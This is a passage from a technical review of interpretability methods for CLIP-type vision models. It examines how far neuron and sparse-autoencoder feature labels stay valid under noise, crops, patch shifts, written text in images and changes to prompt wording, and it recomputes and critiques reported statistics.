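| Fire | 0.377 ± 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.216 (3) | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Australia | 0.314 ± 0.033 | 0.63 | 0.102 (9) | 0.328 | 0.436 |
| Droplets | 0.313 ± 0.028 | 0.63 | 0.157 (7) | 0.634 | 0.526 |
| Trump | 0.239 ± 0.038 | 0.48 | 0.279 (2) | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Raised hand | 0.234 ± 0.035 | 0.47 | 0.177 (6) | 0.840 | 0.563 |
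| Mushroom | 0.168 ± 0.022 | 0.34 | 0.084 (10) | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Sailboat | 0.161 ± 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.136 (8) | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Fashion model | 0.067 ± 0.042 | 0.13 | 0.310 (1) | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 0.040 ± 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.198 (5) | 0.204 | 0.361 |

The mean robustness is 0.239, and the highest score is twelve times the lowest. The order of the lowest scores is uncertain because the standard error for puppies is as large as the score.

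Benign changes contribute to the low scores of at least some neurons, as the benign limits show. Even if optimised changes had reduced the sailboat neuron's activation to zero, the benign half of its score could be no higher than 0.32. Noise and mosaics must therefore have changed its mean activation by at least a factor of three. That could mean a rise, but all the sailboat examples show a fall. By the same reasoning, benign changes altered the mean by more than a factor of two for six of the ten neurons. Allowing for standard errors, this result is clear for the four lowest-scoring neurons and borderline for Trump and raised hand. For the Arabic alphabet neuron, the limit is 0.96, so noise and mosaics may have had almost no effect.

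The thesis's most solid result is that a neuron can separate clean pictures with its concept from those without it almost perfectly, yet lose most of its mean response to noisy pictures in which people still recognise the concept. When Bocini repeated the analysis with a second random seed, the robustness scores changed by 0.0044 on average and by 0.0129 at most, so the result doesn't depend on one particular draw of the noise.

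Selectivity is nearly the same for all ten neurons, partly because of how Bocini selected them and partly because of the formula. The formula depends on the gap between the mean activations on concept and control pictures, measured in standard deviations. A gap of about 4.4 already gives a selectivity of 0.999, near the top of the scale, so the Trump neuron's gap of 8.36 gives almost the same score.

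### Whether the perturbed pictures still stand out

A neuron that loses most of its response may still distinguish its concept from other things, as the invented sailboat neuron did under added noise. Bocini reports no activations for perturbed control pictures, so readers cannot tell from the thesis whether any of the ten neurons still makes that distinction.

Bocini's study comes close to testing this. For each neuron, Bocini calculated the activation that 95% of the clean control pictures stay below, and used this threshold to choose pictures for the human score. Counting how many of the recognised noisy sailboats exceed the same threshold would have needed no new data, although it would have compared noisy sailboats with clean control pictures.

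The activation ratio can also err in the other direction, staying high when a concept's activation has dropped a lot relative to its usual variation. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a much larger experiment. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on each of several thousand concepts, then chooses a class from those scores alone. Zhang and colleagues tested three such models, all of which compute their concept scores from CLIP's image embedding, under ten kinds of corruption at five severities. One model forces its 2,048 activations to add up to 1, so they are all tiny and nearly equal. In that model, dropping random pixels from a photograph of a cockatoo lowered the top concept's activation from 0.00066 to 0.00058, a ratio of 0.88, which would be an excellent robustness score. Measured against its usual variation across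 clean pictures, however, the activation fell from 4.4 standard deviations above average to 1.6, and the model changed its answer from sulphur-crested cockatoo to American egret.

At the highest corruption severity, the top concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures on average, depending on the model. The cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted CLIP embeddings of these pictures averaged 0.72, so an embedding can keep much of its direction even when its top concept changes. These percentages cannot be converted into AUROC, because Zhang and colleagues compared different concepts on the same picture, while a test of one neuron compares its responses to different pictures. Their concepts are also directions in CLIP's final embedding, not single neurons.

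The experiment supports Bocini's finding that some concepts are much more fragile than others, using thousands of concepts instead of ten. In the model with 2,048 concepts, the scores of the most fragile concepts moved two to three times as far as most others, and the order from stable to fragile was largely the same for every corruption. The stable concepts in that model came from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones came from thin, low-resolution slivers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the most fragile 22% to 41% of concepts and retrained the final classification step, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures rose by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, while removing random subsets of the same size never helped.

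### The reported correlations

Bocini reports a rank correlation of −0.76 (p = 0.011) between causal effect and robustness, but the published scores give 0.02. The reported trade-off would mean that the neurons with the most influence on the model's output tend to be the least stable. For ten neurons, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D/990, where D is the sum of the squared differences between each neuron's two ranks. The fashion model neuron ranks first for causal effect and ninth for robustness, which adds 64 to D. The Australia neuron ranks ninth and third, which adds 36, and the sailboat neuron ranks eighth on both, which adds nothing. For all ten neurons, D is 162, which gives the correlation of 0.02. A correlation of −0.76 would need a D of about 290.

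An appendix to the thesis gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the same two columns as −0.13, and computing it from the results table gives the same value. The −0.76 may be left over from an earlier version of the results. Similarly, the table's caption describes the Arabic alphabet neuron as having zero causal effect, but the neuron's row lists 0.207.

The causal measurements look more careful. Bocini multiplied a neuron's activation map by 0 and by 2, reran the rest of the network, and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its original length. Bocini also reran the network with the activation unchanged and required the result to match the original embedding to within one millionth. A formula converts the average shift into a score below 1. Undoing that formula gives shifts of about 9% of the embedding's length for mushroom and 37% for fashion model, which are large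 for one channel out of 2,560.

The thesis also claims that selectivity, causal effect and robustness together predict the human score better than selectivity alone. Bocini reports a rank correlation of 0.33 between the average of the three and the human score. The p-value is 0.347, so two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time. With ten neurons, a correlation must reach roughly 0.65 to pass the usual 0.05 threshold. Recomputing the correlation from the table gives only 0.09. The thesis also reports that the average explains 20 percentage points more of the variance in the human score than selectivity does, but the table gives a difference of less than half a point. Selectivity alone was too easy a baseline in any case, because it hardly varies among these neurons and so cannot explain differences in their human scores.

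The same objection applies to the claim that InterpScore separates neurons better than selectivity does. InterpScore's standard deviation across the ten neurons is 0.0716, against 0.00023 for selectivity, but averaging a constant with random numbers would also produce more variation than the constant alone. InterpScore mostly follows the human score, because that component varies most. In the published table, InterpScore has a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the human score and 0.47 with robustness. The Arabic alphabet neuron has the highest robustness of the ten but ranks seventh on InterpScore. The separate robustness score is therefore more useful than the composite for judging whether an interpretation survives perturbation.

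### Synthetic images that nobody recognised

Bocini also used DeepDream, a feature visualisation method that starts from plain grey, random noise or a simple pattern and adjusts the pixels step by step. Bocini ran 2,000 steps at each of four image sizes, from 72 to 288 pixels per side. In one example, the fire neuron's activation rose from 0.000 to 74.183.

DeepDream produced images that activated the Trump neuron more than any photograph did, but they look like abstract, psychedelic patterns, and nobody recognised Trump in them. Bocini takes such results as a sign that a neuron responds to "syntactic tricks" in the pixels and not to meaningful content. The finding does show that a very high activation on this neuron does not guarantee a picture related to Trump, which refutes the most literal form of the interpretation. It is much weaker evidence about photographs, since nearly all the dataset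 images that activated the neuron most strongly in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* did relate to him.

Networks may process synthetic images quite differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in Inception-V1, an older image classifier. They took neurons in the last layer, which each stand for a known class, created an image to maximise each neuron's activation, and compared these images with photographs layer by layer. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as different from those for a synthetic cat image as from those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity between the cat photograph and the synthetic cat image rose only in the last third.

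Geirhos and colleagues also altered a network so that one neuron responded to feathers in photographs while its maximising image showed a donut. Altering the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy on photographs by less than half a percentage point. A maximising image can therefore badly mislead readers about how a neuron responds to ordinary pictures. Nobody tampered with CLIP in this way, and neither experiment used CLIP or DeepDream, but the results make it risky to infer from an unrecognisable synthetic image that the neuron doesn't respond to Trump in photographs.

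Synthetic images can give people some idea of what activates part of a network. In Borowski (2020), *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, people looked at images that strongly activated part of a network, then predicted which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing natural ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

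The method used to produce a synthetic image also affects whether people recognise it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used several methods to make images for the same ImageNet classes in the same network, then had CLIP classify them. CLIP assigned the intended class to 6.7% of the images from an older method, 66.6% of those from the paper's new method, and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, free descriptions of the new method's images also came closer to the right class. The new method matches the network's internal activations to those for real photographs, so some of the recognisable content may come from the photographs rather than the neuron.

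Bocini acknowledges this dependence on method. The thesis includes a second set of synthetic images made with Lucid, a tool that tends to produce images people can interpret, though they often activate the neuron less. Only the DeepDream images count towards the human score. If all 30 clean pictures of a concept are above the threshold and people recognise every one, five unrecognised DeepDream images lower the score from 1 to 0.86. Replacing them with Lucid images could raise it again without any change to the neuron.

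## Testing crops and small shifts

In a vision transformer, a crop changes three things at once, even though it seems gentle. It leaves the remaining pixels as they were, whereas noise and mosaics damage the pixels that show the concept, and CLIP was trained on random crops.

A crop changes which content is visible, so a sailboat near the edge may lose its sail. It also changes the position code of each patch. CLIP's transformers add a learned vector to every patch to mark its place in the grid, so a hull that moves from column 5 to column 4 enters the network with a different vector. A crop changes the surrounding patches too, and attention lets every patch use information from all the others. A feature's activation on the hull may therefore depend on a strip of sea that is now out of the frame.

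Some networks depend heavily on patch position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four non-CLIP transformers that also add a learned position vector to each patch. In each model, about 20 of the 3,840 SAE features were tied to particular rows or columns of patches. Swapping these features' values between patches, without changing the image, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) lists positional features in CLIP too.

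A feature's activation can also depend on parts of the image away from where it peaks. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" feature in a CLIP model whose activation peaks on a patch of bare floor. They traced the activation back to a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They checked 100 features per layer by hand and judged that about 14% of those in layer 22 peaked away from their evidence in this way. If a crop keeps the floor and cuts off the pills, the activation should fall, but this doesn't count against the interpretation. A tester checking whether the concept survived a crop therefore has to look for the pills, even though the activation is highest on the floor.

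### Two crops that share most of their patches

Ro and colleagues remove one of the three changes from the comparison. CLIP-B/16, the smallest of the three CLIP models they tested, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. They resize a picture to 240 by 240 pixels, one patch more in each direction, and take one 224-pixel crop from the top left corner and another from the bottom right. The second crop therefore sits one patch further right and one patch further down.

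The two crops overlap in a region of 13 by 13 patches, and each of these patches has the same pixels in both crops. Ro and colleagues compare only these 169 patches. Since the pixels match, any difference in a feature's activation on a patch must come from the change in its position code, the change in 27 of the 196 patches that attention can draw on, or both. The procedure does not separate these two causes.

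The shift has to be a whole number of patches. After a shift of five pixels, the grid would cut the picture in different places and no patch would have an exact counterpart. For a convolutional model such as RN50x4, it makes sense to shift by whole steps of the activation map. Its 9 by 9 map covers a 288 by 288 pixel image, so each step corresponds to 32 pixels.

### From two activation maps to one score

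For each SAE feature, Ro and colleagues find the five pictures that activate it most and make the two crops of each. This gives two activation maps per picture, which they restrict to the area where the crops overlap. They divide each map by its total, so its values sum to 1, and compute the earth mover's distance between the two. This is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of activation moved times the distance it moves, measured in patches.

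The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) is the average of this distance over the five pictures, divided by the diagonal of the overlap so that models with different grids are comparable:

CDS = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / (5 × g√2)

Here g is the number of patches along one side of the overlap and d₁ to d₅ are the five distances.

In an invented example, a model has a 4 by 4 grid, which leaves a 3 by 3 overlap between the two crops. In the first crop, a feature has an activation of 3 on the centre patch, 1 on the patch to its right and 0 elsewhere. In the second crop, it has an activation of 2 on each of those two patches. Dividing by the total of 4 gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first map, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. Turning one map into the other requires moving at least 0.25 of the activation by one patch, so the distance is 0.25. The diagonal is 3√2, or 4.24, and the picture's contribution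 is 0.25 / 4.24 = 0.06. If the whole activation had moved from the top left patch of the overlap to the bottom right one, the distance would have been 2.83 and the result 0.67, the highest possible on this grid.

Ro and colleagues plotted the scores of all features in three CLIP models. Most features form one large peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores, and the researchers placed a cut-off between them. The cut-offs look less arbitrary when converted back into patches.

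| Model | Overlap | Cut-off | Cut-off in patches | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 13 by 13 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 17,329 | 7,247 (29%) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 15 by 15 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 27,887 | 4,881 (15%) |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 23 by 23 | 0.13 | 4.2 | 22,323 | 10,445 (32%) |

An "unstable" feature is therefore one whose activation moves by several patches, on average, when the frame moves by one patch in each direction. Five pictures are a small sample for this classification, because a single picture can decide it. In CLIP-B/16, a feature counts as unstable if its activation does not move in four pictures but moves 13 patches in the fifth.

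### Outlier tokens

Much of the movement comes from outlier tokens, which are patches whose vectors become far longer than the rest inside the network, typically in plain background such as sky. Ro and colleagues counted a patch as an outlier if its vector was longer than 60 in CLIP-B/16, or 100 in the two larger models. They measured how the extra output token's attention to the patches shifts between the two crops, separately for ordinary and outlier patches, over 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

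| Model | Ordinary patches | Outlier patches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 1.5 | 5.2 |

These are earth mover's distances in patches, averaged over all attention heads. As a rough comparison, two randomly chosen patches are about 6.8 patches apart on a 13 by 13 grid and about 12 apart on a 23 by 23 grid. A lone outlier in CLIP-B/16 therefore moves nearly as far as it would if its new position were chosen at random, while one in the 336-pixel model moves less than half as far as it would under random placement.

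The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary patches, because their attention is spread over most of the grid and so cannot move far, whereas outliers are few. Comparing outliers with an equally small number of highly attended ordinary patches would be fairer. Still, the gap is wide and does not depend on the size of the shift. When Ro and colleagues moved the crop by one to six patches in the 336-pixel model, the distance stayed between 5.2 and 6.9 for outliers, against 1.5 to 2.0 for ordinary patches, so even a one-patch shift rearranges the outliers.

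The unstable SAE features are largely the ones active on these outliers. In CLIP-B/16, the unstable group's average activation was 83.5 on outlier patches and 1.7 on ordinary ones, while the stable group's was 10.4 on outlier patches and 31.5 on ordinary ones. The pattern is less clear in the 336-pixel model, where even the stable group was more active on outliers.

### What the stable and unstable features contribute

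To find out what each group does, Ro and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the patch embeddings and trained linear classifiers on the remainder. The tasks were naming the main object (ImageNet), labelling every pixel with a category (segmentation), and estimating how far away each pixel is (depth). In the table, higher is better for classification and segmentation, and lower is better for depth error.

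| Model | Removed | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Nothing | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| | Unstable features | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| | Stable features | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Nothing | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| | Unstable features | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| | Stable features | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Nothing | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
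| | Unstable features | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| | Stable features | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Segmentation gives the clearest result. Removing the stable features lowers the score by 38% to 55%, while removing the unstable ones hardly changes it. The stable features therefore carry most of the information about what is where in an image. The small gains in classification are weaker evidence because each number is the best of five training runs.

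The stable group is also two to six times as large as the other, and removing more features would do more damage even if the split were random. A random group of the same size and activity would have been a useful control.

Removing the stable features from the 336-pixel model's embeddings raises classification accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%. The unstable features may not account for all of that accuracy, because the SAE fails to capture about 12% of the variance in the embeddings, and the subtraction leaves that part in. Still, an embedding dominated by features that jump around the grid can evidently be used to classify images very well.

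### A response that moves is not a concept that is lost

Ro and colleagues interpret instability as a sign that a feature carries information about the whole image, in which case it matters little which patch holds that information. Work on outlier tokens mostly supports this interpretation. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on single patch vectors from OpenCLIP-B, an openly trained CLIP model. The classifiers reached 59% accuracy on ImageNet with a random ordinary patch and 69% with a random outlier. The outliers were much worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch.

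Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, moved the outliers directly. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 were consistently highly active where outliers formed. When they copied these neurons' peak activations to another patch and set the activations to zero everywhere else, the outlier appeared at the new place. They could even arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Moving the outliers to an added token outside the picture left the model's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%, while deleting the activations reduced performance by about 20%. The location of these activations therefore hardly matters, as long as they are present.

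Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) report some contrary evidence in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained SAEs on the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors in DINOv2-small, a model trained without text. The features mostly described background and texture, and deleting the five most active ones changed the model's representation by only 0.31%. But Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in that model's final layer, so these patches may have been fairly ordinary.

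An unstable feature does not necessarily detect an image-wide concept. Ro and colleagues report that some unstable features respond most strongly to pictures with little in common, and a feature may mark outliers regardless of what they show. The score cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only pictures that activate the feature strongly. To learn whether an unstable "harbour" feature still tracks harbours, a tester also needs shifted pictures of other places.

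Whole models can also respond differently to a shifted crop while still predicting the same class. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved a crop by one pixel and compared OpenCLIP's embeddings. The most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class changed in 18% of cases, but the predicted class changed in under 6%. With shifts of nine pixels, the figures were 30% and 9%. Pictures within a class have similar embeddings, so a slight change in one embedding can change its nearest neighbour without changing the predicted class.

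Segmentation can also survive a shift. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted pictures cyclically, so that whatever left one side came back on the other, and then shifted DINOv2's features back into place. A linear classifier scored 0.760 on these features, compared with 0.762 on the originals. Turning the pictures upside down lowered the score to 0.476.

### How pooling changes the result

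Which of these changes count as failures depends on the measure the tester chooses. Here are four invented features on the 3 by 3 overlap. The first ratio divides the second map's maximum by the first map's maximum, and the second ratio does the same with the means. The "same patch" ratio takes the patch with the highest activation in the first crop and compares its activation between the two crops. The last column is the normalised distance for one picture.

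| What happens | First crop | Second crop | Maximum | Mean | Same patch | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It moves | 4 at top left | 4 at bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| It fades | 4 at centre | 0.4 at centre | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| It spreads | 9 at centre | 1 on every patch | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| The background clears | 4 at centre, 0.5 elsewhere | 4 at centre, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |

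The fading feature gets a perfect stability score despite losing nine tenths of its activation, because dividing each map by its total removes any change in strength. If the activation fell to zero, the score would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Robustness tests that use the CDS should also report the total activation.

The moving feature fails only the measures that depend on location. This failure is enough to reject the interpretation "active on the patches that show a sailboat", but not "active when the picture contains a sailboat", which should be tested with a pooled value.

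Maximum and mean activations disagree most under ordinary crops, which CLIP's preprocessing enlarges back to full size. Suppose a sailboat covers 4 of 196 patches, and a neuron's activation is 5 on those patches and 0 on the rest. Cropping to the middle half of the picture in each direction doubles the boat's width and height, so it now covers 16 patches. The maximum is still 5, but the mean rises from 0.10 to 0.41. This fourfold increase would look like a large change in the neuron, although only the boat's size has changed. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes the general point that both kinds of pooling ignore where an object is, and that maximum pooling should also ignore its size.

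Maximum pooling also seems to be better at detecting concepts in transformers. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested concept directions in a Llama model that takes images. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the maximum over patches detected concepts with an F1 score of 0.83 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.67 for the mean. The mean does worse because most patches showing a concept have activations no higher than patches without it, and averaging dilutes the few that stand out. For SAE features, which are mostly zero anyway, it mattered less how narrow a range of top activations the researchers counted. The maximum is a reasonable default for a crop test, and reporting the mean as well helps catch changes in the extent of activation across the image.

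### Choosing the shifts

The reported result also depends on how many shifts are tested. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and asked five openly available image-text models the same questions. An average shift changed 4% to 8% of the answers, depending on the model, but 11% to 24% of the pictures had at least one changed answer across all the shifts. The second figure grows as more shifts are added, so it is comparable between studies only if they use the same shifts.

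Testing several shift sizes is still worthwhile, because a small shift can miss a serious error. For example, a feature might be active along row 5 of any picture. When the crop moves by one patch, row 5 falls on different pixels, so the active band appears one patch away on the overlap. In CLIP-B/16, that gives a score of about 0.05, well below the cut-off of 0.14, so the feature counts as stable even though it tracks no content. A shift of four patches raises the score to 0.28, which is above the cut-off. A feature that follows a sailboat would stay on the same pixels after both shifts.

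## Testing written words, prompt wording and text format

A tester can use noise and crops on any vision network. With an image-text model, the tester can also change the words written in the picture, the words in the list from which a neuron gets its label, and the words in the prompt, if the model takes one.

### Words written in the picture

Some CLIP neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. In 2021, OpenAI described neuron 1330 as a finance neuron because it responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. Photographs of handwritten text often fooled the model too.

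The label determines whether the neuron's response to a photograph of a dog with dollar signs on it counts as a failure. The response refutes "piggy banks", because a person sees no piggy bank in the photograph, but it fits "money, shown or written". The tester therefore has to decide before the test whether the written form belongs to the concept. Dollar signs do not name anything in the label, so a test that adds only the name could miss this trigger. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also examined how neurons responded to images of dictionary words, which is an easy way to find triggers that nobody thought of.

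Later CLIP models have the same weakness. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five vision transformers from OpenCLIP. On average, the models correctly classified 81.5% of clean pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, but only 57.7% of a similar set to which an image editor had added the name of a wrong class, in forms such as a neon sign or watermark. Liu and colleagues traced much of this drop to certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between patches. Stopping these heads from passing on information from the patches raised accuracy on the pictures with wrong names to 76.7% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.4 points, so the models' response to lettering is partly separate from their response to objects.

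Information about a word written on a picture can reach the final layer of an image-text model. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes an experiment in which a wrong class name was written at a random place on each picture and a linear classifier was trained to identify the name from the model's summary token. At the final layer, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time in every OpenCLIP model tested. Neurons in late layers can thus draw on the written word as well as the object.

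### Separating the word from the lettering

If adding the written word "sailboat" to a picture of a kitchen raises a neuron's activation, the cause may be the word's meaning, its letters, or the box it is printed in. Comparing four additions of the same size, in the same position, can tell these apart: the concept's name, an unrelated word of equal length, a meaningless string made from the same letters, and a blank box. The following three invented neurons are all labeled "sailboat".

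| Added to a kitchen picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank box | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "tbaloisa" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "doorbell" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "sailboat" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron A responds to the name, B to any lettering, and C to the edges of the box, but the last row alone would not distinguish them. The tester should also make the same additions to the sailboat pictures, where "doorbell" may lower the activation even though the boat is still in full view. Such a drop would count against the interpretation regardless of what the tester decided about written names.

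Liu and colleagues ran similar controls on attention heads. They placed real words, scrambled letter shapes, a texture, a solid rectangle or nothing in the same strip beside each picture, and ranked the heads by how much their response depended on the strip. Scrambled letters gave a similar ranking to real words, with a rank correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in the larger ViT-H/14. These heads evidently respond to how writing looks, whether or not it is readable.

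Liu and colleagues compared each ranking of heads with the benefit of muting each head separately. In ViT-H/14, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.39 for rankings from real or scrambled letters and at most 0.175 for rankings from strips without letters. In ViT-B/16, a blank or solid strip did about as well as real words (roughly 0.55 against 0.57). Some of ViT-B/16's apparent text heads may simply respond to borders, which a test without the blank strip would not have shown.

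Whole heads barely distinguish words from scrambled letters, but many of the features inside them respond to particular words, so a test of single neurons needs both controls. Liu and colleagues also split each head's output into sparse features, much as an SAE does, and spread 100 words over 2,500 pictures. Among the features that responded to text in one late layer of ViT-B/16, 69% had the same word on at least five of their ten most activating pictures. If all the words were equally common, ten pictures drawn at random would include at least five with the same word about once in 400,000 draws.

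Text placed over a picture may hide the object being tested, such as a boat. Liu and colleagues avoided this by squeezing the picture to 80% of its width or height and writing in the strip this freed. The right baseline is the same squeezed picture with a blank strip, so that only the text differs. An image editor produces more natural-looking signs, but it may repaint other parts of the picture.

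Researchers should not use CLIP to score the results here either. One measure in the same study scores a feature by how similar its top pictures are in CLIP's embedding space. On clean pictures, the resulting ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 correlated at 0.61 with the benefit of muting them. The correlation fell to 0.17 when the researchers wrote words from a set of five on the pictures, because CLIP gives pictures with the same word similar embeddings. When they measured similarity with DINOv2, a model trained without text, the correlation rose from 0.52 on clean pictures to 0.59 on pictures with words.

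### Small edits and CLIP's text encoder

CLIP's text encoder has its own sensitivity to changes that a reader would ignore. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, took 190 queries written for a video search competition, altered them, and compared how seven CLIP-type models ranked about a million video frames before and after. None of the seven was OpenAI's original CLIP. The alterations fell into three classes:

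- lexical: typing errors, changes of case, added or missing punctuation
- syntactic: keeping only the nouns or keywords, with or without shuffling them
- semantic: synonyms and paraphrases, which change the words but keep the meaning

To compare two rankings, Tran and Rossetto used rank-biased overlap. At each depth k, this measure takes the share of the top k images that the two rankings have in common, and then averages the shares with weights that shrink by 1% per rank. The first 100 depths carry 63% of the weight. Instability is 1 minus the overlap, so it is 0 for identical rankings. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra division by k, which would give even identical rankings an instability of 0.95. The reported values are mostly far lower, so they must come from a version without it.)

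Baseline instability was 0.568, which is high for edits meant to preserve meaning. Syntactic and semantic edits disturbed the rankings most. Dropping words was generally more disruptive than shuffling them, as if the encoder treated a query largely as an unordered collection of words. Lexical edits disturbed the rankings less, but even a full stop at the end of a query could change which images came first. Most of the models convert text to lower case before encoding it, so their rankings were identical for queries in all capitals and all lower case.

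Brittleness relates the change in the ranking to the change in the embedding:

brittleness = log (instability × average distance between different queries / distance between the original and the edited query)

Suppose different queries are 0.5 apart on average. Adding a full stop moves a query by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, while a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.8. The quantity in brackets is 10 for the full stop and 2 for the paraphrase, so the full stop counts as the more brittle case even though it changed the ranking less. Tran and Rossetto found that changes to punctuation and case disturbed the rankings out of proportion to how far they moved the embedding.

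Part of this pattern comes from the arithmetic. For a small rotation θ, the cosine distance is about θ²/2, while an image's similarity to the query changes roughly in proportion to θ. Halving the rotation therefore halves the changes in similarity but quarters the distance, so small edits would tend to score as brittle even in a perfectly smooth embedding space. The raw instability is easier to interpret because adding a full stop should leave it at zero.

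### Labels that depend on the word list

Several automatic methods use the same text encoder to label neurons. In CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng keep the list of candidate words independent of the probing images, so anyone can swap in another list. The label depends on each word's scores with the images, so a text edit that changes those scores may change the label even if the neuron, its activations and the images stay the same.

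Invented scores for one neuron show how little this takes.

| Word list | "sailboat" | "yacht" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare words | 0.262 | 0.259 | sailboat |
| "a photo of a ..." | 0.281 | 0.284 | yacht |
| Word with a full stop | 0.258 | 0.251 | sailboat |
| Average of the three | 0.267 | 0.265 | sailboat |

Tran and Rossetto tested search queries, not neuron labels, so their figures can't be used to predict how often this happens with neurons. A match over thousands of probing images may be more stable than the top of a search ranking. But a list of 20,000 words contains many near-synonyms, and any of them can replace a label by scoring slightly higher.

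*From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, proposes discarding labels whose similarity score is too low. This removes labels from neurons that match no word well, but the neuron in the table would keep its label because its two best words both match. A small gap between the scores of the best and second-best words is a better warning that a label is unreliable.

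Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, labelled SAE features in CLIP differently. They averaged the embeddings of the pictures that most activate a feature, then scored each candidate label by its cosine similarity to that average, minus the similarity of an empty prompt. The subtracted value is the same for every candidate, so it helps to decide whether the best label is a good match but doesn't affect which label scores highest. Changing the template can still reorder the candidates. The candidates were ImageNet class names, and many features, such as those for "clipart" and "US states", had no good match among them. The top label for such a feature is only the least bad of several poor candidates, and is probably easy to displace.

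*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists the prompt template among the settings to choose for its labelling procedure, along with the number of example pictures and the pooling method. Testing this choice takes little compute because the tester can keep the activations and image embeddings, embed the word list in five or ten formats, and repeat only the matching step. The share of neurons whose label changes measures the instability that comes from text alone. A study that perturbs the pictures should report this share, unadjusted, alongside its own results.

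Averaging over formats will make many labels more stable but not more precise. When Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to classify pictures, templates such as "an image of" helped more with distracting text in the pictures than with words that have two meanings. If a neuron is labelled "crane" under every template, the reader still won't know whether it responds to birds or machines.

### How neurons in generative models get their labels

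LLaVA and similar models pass the output of an image encoder, along with a prompt, to a language model, which writes an answer. Each neuron in the language model has one activation for every token, whether the token represents part of the image or part of the text.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified neurons in LLaVA 1.5 as visual, textual or multi-modal. The model's language layers contain 352,256 neurons. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and kept the 50 samples that activated each neuron most. They then scaled activations so that each neuron's maximum was 10. A sample counted as visual if more than four image tokens had activations above 2, as textual if more than two text tokens had activations above 3, and as multi-modal if it met both conditions. They determined each neuron's type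 from the proportion of each kind of sample among its 50. Only 5.4% of neurons were visual with a probability above 80%, and 5.5% were multi-modal.

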